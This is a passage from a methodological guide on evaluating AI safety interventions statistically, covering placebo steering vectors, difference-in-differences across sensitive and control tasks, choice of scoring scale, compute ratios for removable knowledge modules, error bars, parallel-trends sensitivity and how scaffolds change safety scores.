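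The tests are also too imprecise for the 1-point budget. Suppose steering changes 10% of a model's answers on a 1,500-question test, half of them from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. The true loss is zero, but the 95% interval extends about 1.6 points on either side of the estimate, so a harmless setting would usually fail. Raj accepts that uncertainty may explain some of the failures.

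New questions from the same benchmarks can reveal lucky passes but not damage to abilities that those benchmarks don't measure. Raj therefore took the settings chosen with the 3-point budget and ran two tests that hadn't been used in the tuning. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.24 percentage points on average. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63%, which means that the models had become worse at predicting it.

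The mathematics result for any single setting is uncertain, because Raj used only 64 problems and just 14 of the 56 settings showed a clear drop. The average drop is still more than three times the intended budget. The rise in perplexity was strongly related to the strength of the push, which suggests that general disturbance caused much of it. Running the placebo vectors on the same two tests would show how much of it general disturbance caused.

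An evaluator should keep at least one control task out of tuning, preferably one that needs different skills from the tasks used for tuning. If mathematics is the held-out task and the evaluator lowers the steering strength to improve the mathematics result, mathematics becomes a tuning benchmark too, and the next check needs another task.

### How common placebos fail

Luo and colleagues used cosine similarity to examine what steering placebos have in common with the real vector. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. Their main test used a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic and 960 placebos at a matched dose. A third of the placebos were random directions, a third were random mixtures of the eight directions in which the model's activations vary most, and a third came from shuffled labels.

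| Placebo | Standard deviation of cosine with real vector | Cosine of at least 0.5 | Effect at least as large as the real vector's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.014 | 0% | 0 of 320 |
| Mixture of main directions | 0.338 | 7.8% | 0 of 320 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4 of 320 |

In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are nearly at right angles to the real vector. They still had 26.5% of its effect on average, so about a quarter of the apparent effect came from disturbing the model at all. Placebos with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the real vector had 73% of its effect, and those with a similarity of about 0.5 had 85%, so a vector doesn't have to be very close to the real one to beat random directions. Beating them therefore shows that direction matters, but not that the evaluator has found the one direction that represents sycophancy.

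Shuffled labels have the opposite problem, because they can recreate the vector they are meant to replace. For example, four pairs of answers might have activations that all differ by the same vector, d, so the real average is also d. If random shuffling reverses the labels of one pair, the average becomes half of d, and scaling it back to full strength gives d again. If it reverses three pairs, the same scaling gives −d. In real data, the difference varies between pairs, so less of the original direction survives.

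Luo and colleagues give a formula for how much to expect. If dᵢ is the difference for pair i, and u is a vector of length 1 in the real direction, the standard deviation of the cosine is roughly

A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where rms is the root mean square, a kind of average. A is close to 1 when every pair differs mainly along the same line and close to 0 when the pairs have little in common. For the Qwen vector, A was 0.606. The number of pairs doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more data won't solve the problem. Across 21 sets of activations from two series of Qwen models, between 15% and 48% of shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5.

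All four shuffled placebos that did better than the real vector had cosines above 0.8 with it. They were nearly copies of it, so their success is weak evidence against the vector. Luo and colleagues point out that this overlap limits which alternatives the statistical test can rule out, though it doesn't make the test invalid. They recommend publishing A and the cosines alongside the result, which takes almost no extra computing.

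A later experiment reversed exactly half of the pairs in each block of 16. In the example with identical pairs, the differences would then cancel completely. This method should therefore leave less of the real direction, but it may not remove all of it.

The evaluator also needs to know that a vector with a real effect can pass the test. Luo and colleagues checked this with a vector that has an obvious effect: it makes a model continue English text in French. This vector beat all three kinds of placebo in both models they tried. If it had failed too, the sycophancy vector's failure would have been only weak evidence against that vector.

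Random directions can also be too weak a comparison in studies of training. Nadaf measured whether the first step of fine-tuning on different datasets pushes a model towards misaligned answers. A step on insecure code had a cosine similarity of 0.0192 with the direction that favours such answers, thousands of times higher than a random step. But a step on ordinary, harmless conversation scored 0.0233, so a comparison with the random step alone would have made insecure code look uniquely harmful.

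A vector that beats every placebo may still not do what its name suggests. Luo and colleagues tested their sycophancy vectors on questions where the user was wrong and on matching questions where the user was right. Across two models and two scoring methods, all four results improved when the user was wrong, but three got worse when the user was right. In those three cases, the model seems to have become more likely to contradict people in general, which only the questions where the user was right could reveal.

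### When a placebo has an effect of its own

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built steering vectors for two simple language tasks. They compared each vector with others of the same length and scored the effects on a scale where 1 is the improvement from copying in activations from a correct run at every later layer.

| Vector | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
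|---|---|---|
| Vector for the task | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Three other vectors built from real activations | 0.612 to 0.665 | between −0.316 and 0.085 |
| Random vector | 0.175 | between −0.316 and 0.085 |

In Llama, only the vector for the task had a large effect. In Qwen, the other three structured vectors all did better than the task vector. Two of them came from correct examples of the same task, so one might expect them to help. The third came from a different task, and its success is harder to explain. If the only comparison had been a random vector, the Qwen result would have looked fairly specific to the task.

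The dose may be part of the reason. The Qwen vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between the model's activations on correct examples and on scrambled ones. When Shih and colleagues shortened it to that length, its effect fell to 0.007. An evaluator who finds that placebos have an effect could repeat the comparison at several doses to see whether the real vector has a larger effect than the placebos at lower ones.

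Even a random vector can change behaviour in a consistent direction. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steered a 32-billion-parameter model to write stories with more or fewer "social" events (changes in the relationships between characters). They used one random direction as a placebo, which lowered the share of social events by 6.58 and 7.81 percentage points at the two highest steering strengths.

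At the lower of these two strengths, steering towards social events raised their share by 17.13 points compared with no steering, and steering away lowered it by 24.36. Compared with the placebo, the rise was 23.70 points and the fall was 17.78. If the placebo's effect is typical of steering at that strength, the model responds more to steering towards social events than away from them, the opposite of the pattern in the comparison with no steering. But another random direction might have had no effect, or raised the share, so a single placebo isn't enough to tell which response is larger.

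Reversing the real vector is a useful extra check, because if the effect depends on direction, the reversed vector should move the score the other way. It did so for Luo and colleagues, whose Qwen vector raised the score by 4.23 and lowered it by 3.90 when reversed. In Raj's study, a judge rated hallucination in free writing on a scale from 0 to 4. The average rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 whether Raj steered hallucination up or down, which looks more like a side effect of disturbing the model than control over hallucination.

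The number of placebos limits how strong the evidence can be. If an evaluator tests B placebos and k of them do at least as well as the real intervention, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 placebos, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%. Luo and colleagues compared their vector with three kinds of placebo and wanted a 1% threshold. Correcting for three comparisons multiplies the smallest p-value by three, so they needed at least 299 placebos of each kind. That is feasible for vectors, but few teams could fine-tune 299 models, let alone pretrain them. An evaluator with only a handful of placebo models should report each one's score next to the real result, because the range shows how much the outcome depends on the choice of placebo.

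## Calculating the effect and choosing the scale

An evaluator who tests a model on sensitive and control tasks, before and after an intervention, has four scores and wants one estimate of the targeted effect. Suppose the sensitive score falls from 50% to 40% and the control score from 90% to 82%. Every question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Whether the intervention reduced performance more on the sensitive tasks depends on the scale used to compare the two drops.

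### From four scores to one estimate

Written as a formula, difference-in-differences is

effect = (S₁ − S₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

S₀ and S₁ are the sensitive scores before and after the intervention, and C₀ and C₁ are the control scores. The effect in the example is (40 − 50) − (82 − 90) = −2, so the sensitive score fell 2 percentage points more than the control score.

If the sensitive tasks had lost the same 8 points as the controls, the model would have scored 42% on them instead of 40%. Nobody can observe that 42%, which depends on parallel trends, the assumption that both sets of tasks would have changed by the same amount without a targeted effect.

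A regression gives the same estimate:

score = α + β × sensitive + γ × treated + δ × (sensitive × treated) + error

Each row of data is one answer, scored 100 if right and 0 if wrong. "Sensitive" is 1 for a sensitive question and 0 for a control question, and "treated" is 1 if the answer came from the treated model.

| Term | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| α | 90 | Untreated model's control score |
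| β | −40 | How much lower the untreated model scores on sensitive tasks |
| γ | −8 | Change on the control tasks |
| δ | −2 | Extra change on the sensitive tasks |

The last term, δ, is called the interaction and equals the difference-in-differences estimate. The regression is more work than the subtraction, but it can also handle several control sets, several doses and a separate starting level for each question.

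A placebo intervention allows a third difference, which is the real intervention's difference-in-differences minus the placebo's. Suppose a copy of the model given a placebo at the same dose scores 44% on the sensitive tasks and 83% on the controls. The placebo's difference-in-differences is (44 − 50) − (83 − 90) = +1, and the real intervention's is −2, so the third difference is −2 − 1 = −3.

Both copies started from the same untreated model, so its scores cancel out:

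effect = (S_real − S_placebo) − (C_real − C_placebo) = (40 − 44) − (82 − 83) = −3

If one intervention does more general damage than the other, this calculation requires the extra damage to lower scores on both sets by the same number of points. The total general damage can now differ between the sets. The calculation doesn't correct for spillover, because the placebo leaves out the ingredient that causes it.

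### The same scores on four scales

This table compares the original four scores, without the placebo, on four scales. The last column shows what the model would have scored on the sensitive tasks if they had shown only the same general damage as the controls, measured on each scale.

| Scale | Sensitive tasks | Control tasks | Expected sensitive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points lost | 10 | 8 | 42% |
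| Chance-corrected share kept | 60% | 88% | 47% |
| Log-odds lost | 0.41 | 0.68 | 34% |
| Log-odds lost, after removing guesses | 0.69 | 0.72 | 40% |

The model actually scored 40%. Relative to the expected score, the targeted effect is therefore a fall of 2 points on the first scale, a fall of about 7 on the second, a gain of 6 on the third, and almost zero on the fourth.

The chance-corrected share is the fraction of the score above guessing that remains. The sensitive score fell from 25 points above guessing to 15, and the control score fell from 65 points above guessing to 57. On this scale, the parallel trends assumption is that general damage removes the same fraction of the above-guessing score in each subject.

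The log-odds of a score p is ln(p / (1 − p)). It is 0 at 50%, −0.41 at 40%, 2.20 at 90% and 1.52 at 82%. One percentage point equals about 0.04 on this scale near 50% but about 0.11 near 90%, so the controls' 8-point fall (0.68) is larger than the sensitive tasks' 10-point fall (0.41). Error rates rose from 50% to 60% on the sensitive tasks but nearly doubled on the controls, from 10% to 18%. On this scale, parallel trends means that general damage lowers ability by the same amount on all tasks, as in item response theory.

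The last scale corrects for lucky guesses before taking log-odds. A model that knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 50%. After this correction, the share of answers the tested model knew fell from 33% to 20% on the sensitive tasks and from 87% to 76% on the controls. The log-odds of those shares fell by almost equal amounts. Both log-odds calculations are approximate because they treat all the questions in a set as equally hard.

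An analyst can choose a scale unintentionally by choosing a software command. On the same data, ordinary linear regression gives δ as −2 points, while logistic regression, a standard choice for right-or-wrong outcomes, gives it as +0.28 in log-odds. The positive value suggests that the intervention spared the sensitive tasks.

### When the scale can change the answer

Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) pointed out that memory researchers measure how often people answer correctly but want to learn about something they can't observe, such as the quality of the stored memory. They can usually assume that better memories produce more correct answers, but not that the relationship is linear. Loftus took a result in which people seemed to forget faster in one condition and reanalyzed it under four possible relationships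 between memory quality and correct answers. The conclusion held under two of them, the difference disappeared under the third, and it reversed under the fourth.

*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) uses a driving example to show how this happens. On a 100-kilometre trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but the same 10 km/h increase from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14.

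Some results, which Loftus called crossover interactions, hold on every scale that keeps scores in the same order. In a safety evaluation, a crossover happens when one set's score rises while the other's falls, or when the set that scored higher at first ends up scoring lower. If the sensitive score falls from 70% to 40% while the control score falls from 60% to 55%, the sensitive fall is larger on any such scale because its range contains the whole range of the control fall. The worked example has no crossover, because the sensitive score was below the control score both times.

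The Zephyr model in Diamant and colleagues' unlearning study shows a crossover. Its hazardous-biology score started above its general-knowledge score (65.9% against 58.7%) and ended below it (31.7% against 57.6%), so no change of scale could make the general-knowledge loss larger than the hazardous-biology loss. The comparison with the safe expert questions could still depend on the scale, because Zephyr scored higher on them than on the hazardous questions both before and after unlearning.

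Wagenmakers and colleagues use a separate "borderline" category for results where one set doesn't change at all. In theory, these results also hold on every scale, but only if the change is exactly zero, which a non-significant test can't establish. Many safety papers report this pattern, in which scores fall on the dangerous questions and stay level on the controls.

Crossovers are rare. Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 significant interactions in one year of a journal on ageing and classified only four as crossovers. They also asked 100 people, mostly psychology students and staff, to judge invented results. Only four recognised that one of the interactions could disappear on another scale.

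With three task sets and three doses, an evaluator can sometimes show that no choice of scale would remove the effect, even if the scores don't cross over. The scores below are adapted from Loftus's example.

| Correct answers | Strong dose | Weak dose | Untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Task B | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Task C | 10% | 35% | 55% |

Suppose that, on some scale, a given dose lowers every task's score by the same amount. Task A at the weak dose scores higher than untreated task B, so A's lead over B is larger than the drop from the weak dose. Task B at the strong dose scores higher than task C at the weak dose, so B's lead over C is larger than the extra drop from the strong dose. Together, these imply that A at the strong dose should score higher than untreated C. But A scores 50% and C scores 55%, so no such scale exists. The doses must affect the tasks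 differently, although the test doesn't show which task the intervention targeted. With real data, the evaluator would also have to check that the 5-point gap wasn't due to chance.

### Parallel trends on one scale or on all

Economists have the same difficulty, since wages may follow parallel trends in dollars or in percentages but usually not in both. In *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) showed that the assumption holds on every order-preserving scale in only three cases. In the first, the treated and control groups would have had the same distribution of outcomes in each period without treatment, as they would after random assignment. In the second, neither group's distribution would have changed over time without treatment. The third is a mixture, in which part of the population is effectively randomised and the distribution of outcomes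 for the rest stays the same over time.

Their theorem is about rescaling each individual outcome before averaging. For right-or-wrong answers, this doesn't affect whether trends are parallel, because replacing 0 and 1 with any other two numbers only changes the units. Taking the log-odds of a set's average score rescales after averaging, so parallel trends in percentage points don't imply parallel trends in log-odds.

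For average scores, the assumption can hold on every scale only if general damage affects neither set, or if both sets start at the same score and general damage lowers them to the same score. Matching the starting scores therefore helps even when the evaluator doesn't know which scale is right. If both sets start at 50% and the sensitive set drops to 40% while the control set drops to 45%, the sensitive set's drop is larger on every scale.

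Roth and Sant'Anna also suggest checking for impossible predictions. In a study of minimum wages from 2007 to 2015, assuming parallel trends at every wage level implied that a negative number of people would have earned between about $5 and $7 an hour. Similarly, Diamant and colleagues' Llama model lost 74 points on safe expert biology. Subtracting 74 points from its initial hazardous score of 69.1% predicts a score of about −5%, so percentage points can't be the right scale for that comparison.

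### Choosing a scale in advance

The choice of scale should depend on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator who wants to know how many dangerous questions the model can still answer can use the sensitive score in per cent, without subtracting anything. Testing whether the intervention was selective requires a scale on which general damage alone would move the sensitive and control scores equally.

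Models without the intervention can help identify a suitable scale. Suppose an earlier version of the example's model, saved partway through training, scored 42.5% on the sensitive tasks and 84.8% on the controls. These scores are 7.5 and 5.2 percentage points below the finished model's, so the two differences are unequal in percentage points. After correcting for guessing, however, both scores are 0.50 lower in log-odds. On that scale, the intervention in the example had almost no targeted effect.

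One earlier version of the model isn't enough to choose a scale, because several scales may fit it and still give different results for the treated model. Roth and Sant'Anna similarly warn against choosing a scale because past trends look parallel. It's better to use a range of weaker versions, as when matching questions by difficulty, along with placebo-treated models.

The evaluator should write down the main scale and the reason for choosing it before seeing the treated model's sensitive score. Reporting the result on one or two other scales is still useful. If the sign of the effect changes between scales, as in the example, the conclusion depends on an assumption about how general damage works, and readers need to know what that assumption is.

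### Compute ratio

Loss needs a scale too. A rise of 0.1 may be a small setback on one kind of text and a large one on another. The compute ratio, the same kind of measure as Rathi and Radford's 7,000-fold figure, deals with this by converting loss into an amount of training. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* defines it as

CR(M, D) = L⁻¹(loss of model M on D) / L⁻¹(final loss of baseline on D)

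where D is a dataset and the baseline is an ordinary model trained on everything. The calculation has three steps:

1. Measure the baseline's loss on D about 100 times during training.
2. Fit the curve L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α), where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are constants for that dataset.
3. Use the curve backwards to find the number of steps at which the baseline reached the treated model's loss, and divide that by the figure for the baseline's final loss.

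A ratio of 1 means the treated model predicts the text as well as the finished baseline, and 0.5 means it does as well as the baseline did halfway through training. If s₀ is zero, a loss about 7% higher than the baseline's gives a ratio of 0.5 when α is 0.1 and 0.25 when α is 0.05.

Comparing these ratios across subjects also involves a parallel-trends assumption, which is that general damage acts like stopping training early, at the same point for every subject. This is plausible for a model with too little training, but less so for one damaged by unlearning.

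### Removable modules, with each subject as a control

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* introduces a method called GRAM, which adds a small removable module to the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, for example, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared part of the network does so only some of the time. Deleting the module after training should remove most of what the model knows about virology. Each module can be kept or deleted, so one model with four subjects has 16 possible configurations.

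This design is useful for evaluation because each subject can be both a sensitive task and a control. Virology is the sensitive task when evaluators remove its module and keep the cybersecurity module, and a control when they do the reverse. Averaging over configurations evens out differences in subject difficulty, much as random assignment would. Switching a module on or off also doesn't require another training run, so random variation between runs can't explain the change.

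The simplest experiment used 26-million-parameter models trained on children's stories. Four topics, such as alien encounters, had modules, and the other 44 served as general text. The first three numeric columns show average compute ratios, and the last shows the ratio for kept topics minus the ratio for removed topics.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Kept minus removed |
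|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.938 | 0.952 | 0.766 | 0.186 |
| Data filtering | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.780 | 0.182 |
| MaxEnt (unlearning) | 0.961 | 0.934 | 0.840 | 0.094 |
| DEMix (separate modules) | 0.248 | 0.183 | 0.257 | −0.074 |

DEMix did badly on the removed topics, as intended, but it did even worse on the topics it was supposed to keep, because its modules share too little of the network and each had to learn basic language from a small amount of text. Measured on the removed topics alone, it would have looked like the best method by far. GRAM matched data filtering, which needed a separate training run for each of the five configurations tested.

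A more realistic experiment used 800-million-parameter models and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each subject made up about 0.25% of the training text. The general text included ordinary scientific papers in the same format as the specialist ones, so that the effect of unfamiliar formatting wouldn't be mistaken for missing knowledge. With the virology module on, the ratio for virology was about 0.98. When the researchers turned a module up gradually from zero, the ratio for its subject rose steadily while the ratio for general text stayed flat.

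Another test used models with 400 million parameters and left half the training text without subject labels. Filtering can't remove unlabelled text, and its ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and filtering 0.99, so general damage explains little of the difference.

A smaller test shows why the kept subjects are useful controls. Models usually process several small batches of text before each weight update. The researchers compared two training runs at 200 million parameters, one in which all the batches in each update had the same label and one in which each update mixed labels.

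| Model and batches | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, same label | 0.95 | 0.76 | – |
| Baseline, mixed | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| GRAM, same label | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| GRAM, mixed | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.69 |

GRAM's ratio for the removed subjects is almost the same with same-label batches as with mixed ones. The targeted effect would be 0.24 for same-label batches and 0.30 for mixed ones if general text were the control, so both versions would seem to work. It would be only 0.05 for same-label batches but 0.42 for mixed ones if the kept subjects were the control. Same-label batches made even the baseline worse at all the rare subjects, a problem that barely showed up on general text. In the larger models that used same-label batches, the researchers partly compensated by giving GRAM the specialist text three or four times as often.

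### What loss leaves out

A compute ratio of 0.77 doesn't mean the model kept 77% of an ability. An ordinary model may already have learned most of what it will know about a subject by that point in training, and it may have learned much of it from other texts.

The ratio is also relative to a baseline of the same size. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the filtered ones fell further behind their baselines on the removed subjects. But the larger models were still better at those subjects in absolute terms, according to the researchers' post about *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know its absolute performance.

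Average loss covers every word in a text, including the many that need no special knowledge. In example sentences from the GRAM study, removing a module raised the loss mainly on specialist terms such as "latency" and "fission" and hardly changed it on ordinary words. A modest rise in average loss could therefore reflect a large drop in specialist knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of the research, acknowledges that the team measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they performed real tasks. It's also unclear whether the separation would survive the training that turns a language model into an assistant.

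Evaluators should avoid comparing raw losses between models that tokenize text differently. Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) also argue against this in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*.

### The standard error of the difference

Whatever the scale, the estimate depends partly on which questions the test happens to include. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two models question by question. For right-or-wrong answers, the change on each question is −1 if the answer went from right to wrong, +1 if it went from wrong to right, and 0 otherwise. The standard error of a set's average change is the standard deviation of these values divided by the square root of the number of questions.

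With a standard deviation of 0.5 and 400 questions per set, each average change has a standard error of 0.5/√400 = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. If the two sets are independent, the standard error of the difference-in-differences is

√(2.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.5 points

The 95% interval for the estimate of −2 runs from about −9 to +5. The evaluator would need about 9,800 questions in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points.

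A standard deviation of 0.5 is realistic for the sensitive tasks, if about 18% of answers went from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right. It's probably too high for the controls, because the model initially got only 10% of those wrong. If 10% of the control answers got worse and 2% got better, their standard deviation would be 0.34 and the standard error of the estimate would be about 3.0 points. Treating the before and after scores as if they came from different questions would raise the standard error to 4.3 points.

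The scale also affects statistical significance. With the same answers, the gap between keeping 60% and keeping 88% of the score above guessing has a standard error of about 9 points, so the 28-point gap is clearly significant. But the significance test only accounts for chance in the choice of questions, so it doesn't show whether the assumption behind the scale is right. The evaluator can estimate the standard error for ratios like these by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new sets of questions at random from the originals, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the result each time.

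**Related questions.** Questions about the same passage, or translations of one problem, tend to be right or wrong together, so they contain less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Clustered standard errors allow for this. Miller found that clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points on one reading test, and from 0.86 to 1.62 points on a set of translated mathematics problems. If the 400 questions in each set of the example came in groups of ten, and changes within a group had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would rise from 3.5 to 5.9 points. If each sensitive question has a matched control, the evaluator should take the difference between the two changes in each pair and calculate the standard error from those differences.

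**Repeated answers.** A model whose output is partly random may answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is evenly spread, two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third and six cut it by five-ninths, but no number of answers could cut it by more than two-thirds. Each question's average counts as one observation, so 400 questions with six answers each still give 400 observations. For multiple-choice tests, the evaluator can instead record the probability the model assigns to the correct option, which removes this noise entirely.

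Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, just to reduce noise. In one of his examples, lowering it raises the expected score from 67% to 75% without any change in the model. If this raised the sensitive and control scores by different amounts, the difference could be mistaken for a targeted effect.

A standard error calculated across questions applies only to the particular models tested, and adding questions can't remove the real differences between training runs. To make a claim about a method, the evaluator needs to repeat the training with different random seeds, which change things like the order of the data. Suppose three runs give difference-in-differences estimates of −5, −2 and +1 points. Their average is −2, but with so few runs the 95% interval extends about 7.5 points on either side.

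The GRAM study repeated most experiments three times and reported 90% intervals. Those intervals leave out uncertainty about the baseline, whose results the researchers averaged into a single reference. The scaling results at 2 and 5 billion parameters come from one run each.

### One significant fall and one that isn't

Many papers make the mistake of testing each set separately and concluding that the effect was selective if the sensitive score falls significantly and the control score doesn't. The worked example shows this mistake with only 100 questions in each set and the same standard deviation of 0.5.

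| | Change | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive tasks | −10 points | 5.0 | 0.046 |
| Control tasks | −8 points | 5.0 | 0.11 |
| Difference between the changes | −2 points | 7.1 | 0.78 |

The p-value for the sensitive tasks is just below the usual threshold of 0.05 and the p-value for the control tasks is above it, yet the two changes are almost equal. Only the third row tests whether the intervention affected the sensitive tasks more than the control tasks.

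Gelman (2005), in *the difference*, described this mistake after seeing it in a political scientist's talk and a psychologist's paper within a few weeks. It can happen even when the p-values are far apart. Gelman (2016), in *Marginally Significant Effects as Evidence for Hypotheses*, compared p-values of 0.005 and 0.2. Most readers would take the first as strong evidence and the second as almost none. The two results are about 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. If they come from independent experiments of equal precision, they differ by 1.5 standard errors, and the standard error of that difference is 1.4 times that of either result, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

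The opposite mistake is also possible. With 2,000 questions per set, falls of 10 points on the sensitive tasks and 4 on the control tasks would both be highly significant, and an evaluator who looked only at the separate tests might conclude that the damage was general. But the 6-point difference, with a standard error of about 1.6, would be strong evidence that scores fell more on the sensitive tasks on the percentage-point scale.

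## Testing the assumptions and the claim of no side effects

A difference-in-differences estimate can be precise but wrong if the parallel trends assumption fails. Evaluators can't check that assumption on the treated model, because its sensitive score mixes the targeted effect with any general damage. But they can run the same calculation on models that never had the intervention, where the estimated effect should be zero.

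### Comparisons where nothing should happen

Economists usually check parallel trends by looking at the years before a policy began. If the two groups were already diverging, the policy can't be the only reason they differ afterwards. Instead of earlier years, safety evaluators can use other untreated models and placebo interventions.

The table again uses the invented model whose hazardous-biology score fell from 60% to 42% after unlearning, while its general-biology score fell from 70% to 64%. Each row shows changes in percentage points from the finished, untreated model.

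| Model tested | Hazardous biology | General biology | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, tested again | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Second model, different random seed | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Checkpoint 80% of the way through training | −4 | −3 | −1 |
| Checkpoint halfway through training | −8 | −6 | −2 |
| Smaller model | −12 | −9 | −3 |
| After unlearning cooking texts (placebo) | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| **After unlearning hazardous texts** | **−18** | **−6** | **−12** |

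In the three weaker models, the drop in the hazardous score is about a third larger than the drop in the general-biology score. The treated model lost 6 points on general biology, as much as the halfway checkpoint, so about 2 of the 12 points might be general damage. No such correction seems needed based on the cooking placebo, which is probably the better guide to damage from unlearning.

None of the first six differences is statistically significant if each set has 400 questions and the standard error is about 3.5 points, as in the earlier calculation. The assumption passes this test, but the test is weak because a true difference would have to be about 10 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and the effect itself is only 12 points. Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, point out that economists' tests of earlier trends often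 have the same weakness.

When trends are not parallel, reporting only the analyses that pass the test can bias the estimates and overstate their statistical significance, according to moderndid's *Honest DiD Sensitivity Analysis*, the guide to a statistics package. An evaluator who tries five control tasks and keeps the one that passes takes this risk.

### How large a violation would overturn the result

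Rambachan and Roth replace the pass-or-fail test with a limit on how badly the assumption may fail. They write each estimate as the true effect plus the difference in trends. Before a policy begins, the true effect is zero, so the estimate equals the difference in trends. They assume the difference afterwards is at most M times the largest one seen before, and work out which effects remain possible. Their software, *HonestDiD*, does the calculation.

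The largest difference among the untreated comparisons in the example is 3 points. The last column below widens each range by 7 points on each side as a rough allowance for sampling error.

| M | Largest possible bias | Possible true effect | With sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −12 | −19 to −5 |
| 1 | 3 | −15 to −9 | −22 to −2 |
| 2 | 6 | −18 to −6 | −25 to +1 |
| 4 | 12 | −24 to 0 | −31 to +7 |

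The breakdown value is the value of M at which an effect of zero becomes possible. It is 4 if the scores are exact but about 1.7 once sampling error is included. This simple version treats the 3-point difference as known, whereas Rambachan and Roth's method also allows for the error in estimating it. *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) derives bounds for estimates that use machine learning.

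Rambachan and Roth also offer a limit for violations that grow smoothly. In the example, the gap between the two sets grows by 1 point for every 3 points lost on general biology, so the predicted gap for the treated model is 2 points. If the true slope could be anywhere from zero to twice this rate, the targeted effect is between −12 and −8 points before sampling error.

The evaluator cannot use a statistical test to determine which M is large enough. Damage from unlearning could cause a bias many times larger than any difference between checkpoints. Reporting the breakdown value at least lets readers judge whether a violation of that size is plausible.

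### An unchanged model can seem to change

The easiest comparison in the table is to test the same model again, and it can reveal surprisingly large errors. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined whether an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model improves by training on its own solutions to mathematics problems. They ran the same tests on the trained models and on a frozen copy that had no further training, so any change in the frozen copy's results had to come from the measurement.

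The frozen model answered 200 problems once in each of two tests. In the second test, it missed 9 problems it had solved in the first and solved 6 it had missed. The team had set the temperature to zero, which should make a model choose the same words each time. But a server that processes several requests together can make tiny rounding differences, and one of these can change a word and everything after it. Sending the requests one at a time cut the number of changed results from 16 to 4. When the team instead took 128 answers per problem and counted a problem as solved if the model usually got it right, only one problem changed, from solved to unsolved.

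Another common measure counts problems that a model never solved in 128 attempts before training but solved at least once afterwards. The frozen model scored 28% (7 of 25 previously unsolved problems) without any training. Requiring two correct answers lowered the figure to zero in that comparison, but the average was 5.8% across all 110 before-and-after comparisons that the team could make from 11 tests of the untrained model. One self-trained model's score of 4.8% was therefore no evidence of improvement.

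The false-gain rate is an estimate, so measuring it once isn't enough. With four tests of the frozen model, the estimated rate could be anywhere from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four the team used. The team needed nine tests to get reliably within 2 percentage points of the rate from all 11. Evaluators who train several models often have some of these repeats already, because they test the untreated model at the start of each experiment.

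Testing a frozen model can't detect errors that appear only after training. In the same study, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions picked up their long-winded style. The length limit then cut off 65.3% of its answers, up from 16.5%, which looked like a severe loss of ability. The frozen model's answers stayed the same length, so its results didn't show the problem.

### When two controls disagree

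Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether safety scores change when a model runs inside a scaffold, a program that manages the model's inputs and outputs. The study compared six models answering directly with the same models in three scaffolds:

- ReAct lets the model reason and use simple tools before answering.
- The multi-agent scaffold adds a second copy of the model as a critic.
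- Map-reduce splits the question into parts, has the model answer each one separately, and combines the answers.

Across 60,112 scored answers on four safety benchmarks, map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points, and the other two lowered it by 0.8 each. Map-reduce usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it split up a question, so Gringras ran a separate experiment in which five models answered the same questions with and without the options. These are the results for BBQ (a social bias benchmark) and two control tasks.

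| Task | Questions | Multiple choice | Open answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

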